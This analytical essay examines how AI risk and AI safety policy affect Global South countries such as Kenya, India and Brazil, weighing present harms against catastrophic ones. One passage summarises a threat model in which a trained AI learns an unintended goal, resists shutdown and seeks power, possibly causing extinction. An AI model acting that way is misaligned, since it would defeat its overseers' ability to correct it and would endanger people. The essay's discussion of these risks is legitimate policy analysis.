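In 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or trade on the street. But some of the exposed jobs in Kenya and India depend on customers abroad. Kenya's outsourcing association counts almost two million digital workers, according to Segun and colleagues. If an American insurer replaces its call centre in Nairobi with an AI agent, the insurer keeps the savings, and the American government has no duty to support the Kenyan staff. The Kenyan government would have to support them while losing the taxes they paid.

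Making AI models also harms some people in these countries, before anyone uses the models. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama, an outsourcing firm, paid a few dozen workers in Kenya roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour to read and label text for OpenAI, including descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. The labels helped build a filter against such material, which made the product safer for users everywhere.

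### The charge that catastrophe crowds out present harm

Critics of the focus on catastrophic risk often start from cases like Sama's. The best-known statement of this criticism came in March 2023, when Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist, and three co-authors replied to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that talk of hypothetical dangers from powerful digital minds distracts from what companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power.

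Iluobe and Selvan quote a blunter version from the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who argues that Africa should not even discuss AI while it lacks ordinary electricity. On this view, a government should turn to AI safety only after its hospitals have power. The argument is hard to dismiss when resources are scarce. If a ministry with ten technical staff assigns three to study loss of control over AI, it has three fewer to help people cheated by loan apps.

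*Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found that none named Black communities, although other research documents harms to them in health, hiring and speech recognition. Most abstracts described what a model does, such as complying with a jailbreak, and 37% described no harm. The researchers fear that this narrow view will become the default for evaluating AI, because safety research is overtaking ethics research in the main publication venues.

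The same data count against the idea that research on catastrophic risk crowds out other concerns, since only 28 of the papers (1.3%) dealt with catastrophic risk. If safety research neglects Black communities, the more likely cause is that most of it studies models in isolation. The study is also about race, not countries. In addition, a paper on jailbreaks can protect people it does not mention.

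African governments hardly discuss catastrophic risk, so there is even less reason to think it displaced other concerns in the strategies that Iluobe and Selvan read. Displacement is more plausible at foreign safety institutes, which test heavily for cyberattacks and must divide a fixed budget. Those institutes did help find gaps between safeguards in English and Kiswahili, but a Kenyan clinic would probably prefer that they spent more time testing for wrong medical advice.

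*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field of AI safety should draw no sharp line between catastrophic and other risks. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) adds that slow damage can build up to a catastrophe. It draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes a sudden disaster, such as an AI takeover, from smaller losses that accumulate until a society cannot cope. A country that lost its outsourcing industry, then its tax revenue and then public trust in its elections would be an example of the slower kind.

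### The reply that poorer countries have most to lose

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, make the fullest case against leaving catastrophic risks for rich countries to deal with. They define highly capable AI as AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people can, and argue that it would do harm where many Global South countries are already weak. It could take away the advantage of cheap labour, make frequent armed conflicts deadlier, help authoritarian rulers watch and silence opponents, manipulate people who trust technology, and spread Western values at the expense of local ones.

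Their sixth danger is mass death. Developers train a model partly by rewarding answers that human judges approve of, but judges sometimes approve of bad behaviour by mistake. A capable system could learn a goal its makers never intended, then resist being shut down or seek power because either would help it reach that goal. They warn that, in the worst case, this could end in human extinction.

The claim that the Global South would suffer most rests more on the first five dangers than on the sixth, extinction, which would kill people in every country. Abungu and colleagues argue that these deaths would be especially unjust in countries that had gained little from the technology, but their argument concerns fairness rather than the number of deaths in each country.

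A catastrophe that people survive could harm some countries more than others, and the Covid-19 pandemic gives some idea of what could happen if someone used AI to help create a pathogen. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose of vaccine. The World Health Organization estimated that lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India and Kenya, had 53% of the world's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 but only about two-fifths of its population. Low-income countries had only 4%, less than their share of the population, probably in part because their people are younger, which would have been a disadvantage if the disease had killed children.

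*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* is an August 2025 white paper by 25 authors, most of them at African institutions. Citing Abungu and colleagues, it says that the risks in Africa are "potentially more severe given existing vulnerabilities and resource constraints". It distinguishes immediate risks from remote and possibly catastrophic ones, but nearly all of the paper is about the immediate ones. It proposes an African AI safety institute and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, both of which would be useful against either kind of risk.

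The two papers are less independent than they look, because Cecil Abungu is an author of both. Abungu also wrote an earlier paper on the subject, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), with Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan, and Adan is also an author of the white paper. Canadian and British public money supported the white paper. A sceptic could say that foreign funders imported the concern. That would not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason not to assume that a small group of researchers represents the views of a continent.

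In India, Ravindran and Joshi have called for independent checks and limits on access to powerful systems, which suggests that they see extreme risk as a concern for India too. In Latin America, the research group Riesgos Catastróficos Globales has urged Spanish-speaking governments to plan for rare disasters, including those involving advanced AI. It has also studied how Argentina could feed itself if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocked sunlight. Argentina would start with an advantage because it exports so much food, so poorer countries would not necessarily suffer most from a catastrophe.

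Parts of Abungu and colleagues' case conflict with other evidence. They cite studies in which Brazilians trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, but Pew found Brazilians among the most worried about it. They also wrote in December 2024 that they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI, but Brazil's data protection agency had ordered Meta five months earlier to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts.

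### What a government with few staff should do first

Even a government that accepts the reply might reasonably work on present harm first. The yearly benefit of a measure is roughly

p × N × s × r,

where p is the chance of the harm in a given year, N is the number of people it would affect, s is how badly it would hurt each of them, and r is the share of the harm that the measure prevents.

Suppose that AI-assisted fraud is certain to hurt 100,000 Kenyans a year, and that each injury has a severity of 1. A campaign that prevents a fifth of this harm has a value of 20,000. Now suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that hurts 50 million Kenyans ten times as badly. If diplomacy by Kenya alone removed a thousandth of that risk, its value would be 0.001 × 50,000,000 × 10 × 0.001, or 500. The fraud campaign would have 40 times the value of the diplomacy, even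 though the expected harm from the catastrophe is five times that from fraud.

Preparing for the damage could be worth more than the fraud campaign. If emergency stocks and backup systems for payments and hospitals prevented a tenth of the catastrophe's harm, their value would be 50,000. Nobody knows the real probability of catastrophe, and if it were one in 10,000, the fraud campaign would again be worth more. But backup systems also help in ordinary outages, so the case for them does not depend entirely on a guess about catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that Kenya acts alone. Abungu and colleagues recommend coalitions, which could prevent more of the danger than one country can.

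### Whether positions converged in 2026

Governments came to agree more about cyberattacks. The New Delhi declaration in February did not mention risk. After the Mythos announcement in April, India's cyber agency and its central bank both warned about frontier models. By November, Indonesia's president was calling for AI to stay under human control. Cyberattacks fit Iluobe and Selvan's explanation of why governments act on some risks and not others, since banks are identifiable victims and already have supervisors.

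Rich countries moved in the opposite direction. The Network of safety institutes dropped "Safety" from its name in December 2025, and the United States endorsed New Delhi's text on development a year after refusing to sign the Paris text. There is much less sign of agreement on loss of control. None of the four governments has legally required developers to test for it, and Iluobe and Selvan still found little about it in the African strategies and speeches they read, including some from 2026.

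Disagreement about AI is at least as wide within countries as between them. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, found that in most of the 25 countries surveyed, people over 50 were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned. In Greece, 59% of the older group and 18% of the younger group were mainly concerned, a wider gap than the one between the United States and India. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned.

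Whether Indians seem more worried about AI than Australians depends on who is surveyed. In a Forrester survey, 45% of people in India's big cities thought AI a serious threat to society, compared with 36% of Australians, according to Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety*. In Pew's national sample, which included many people who had never heard of AI, Indians appeared much less worried than Australians. Indians may also be growing more anxious as they learn more about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists India as having the sharpest rise in nervousness about AI.

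Political disagreements within these countries depend more on people's interests than on their region. In Kenya, a senator wanted prison sentences for deploying dangerous systems, while a Senate committee worried about the effect on local innovation. In Brazil, singers and industry wanted opposite things from the same bill. An official who speaks of "the Global South's view" of AI safety at a summit is usually taking one side of an unresolved domestic debate.
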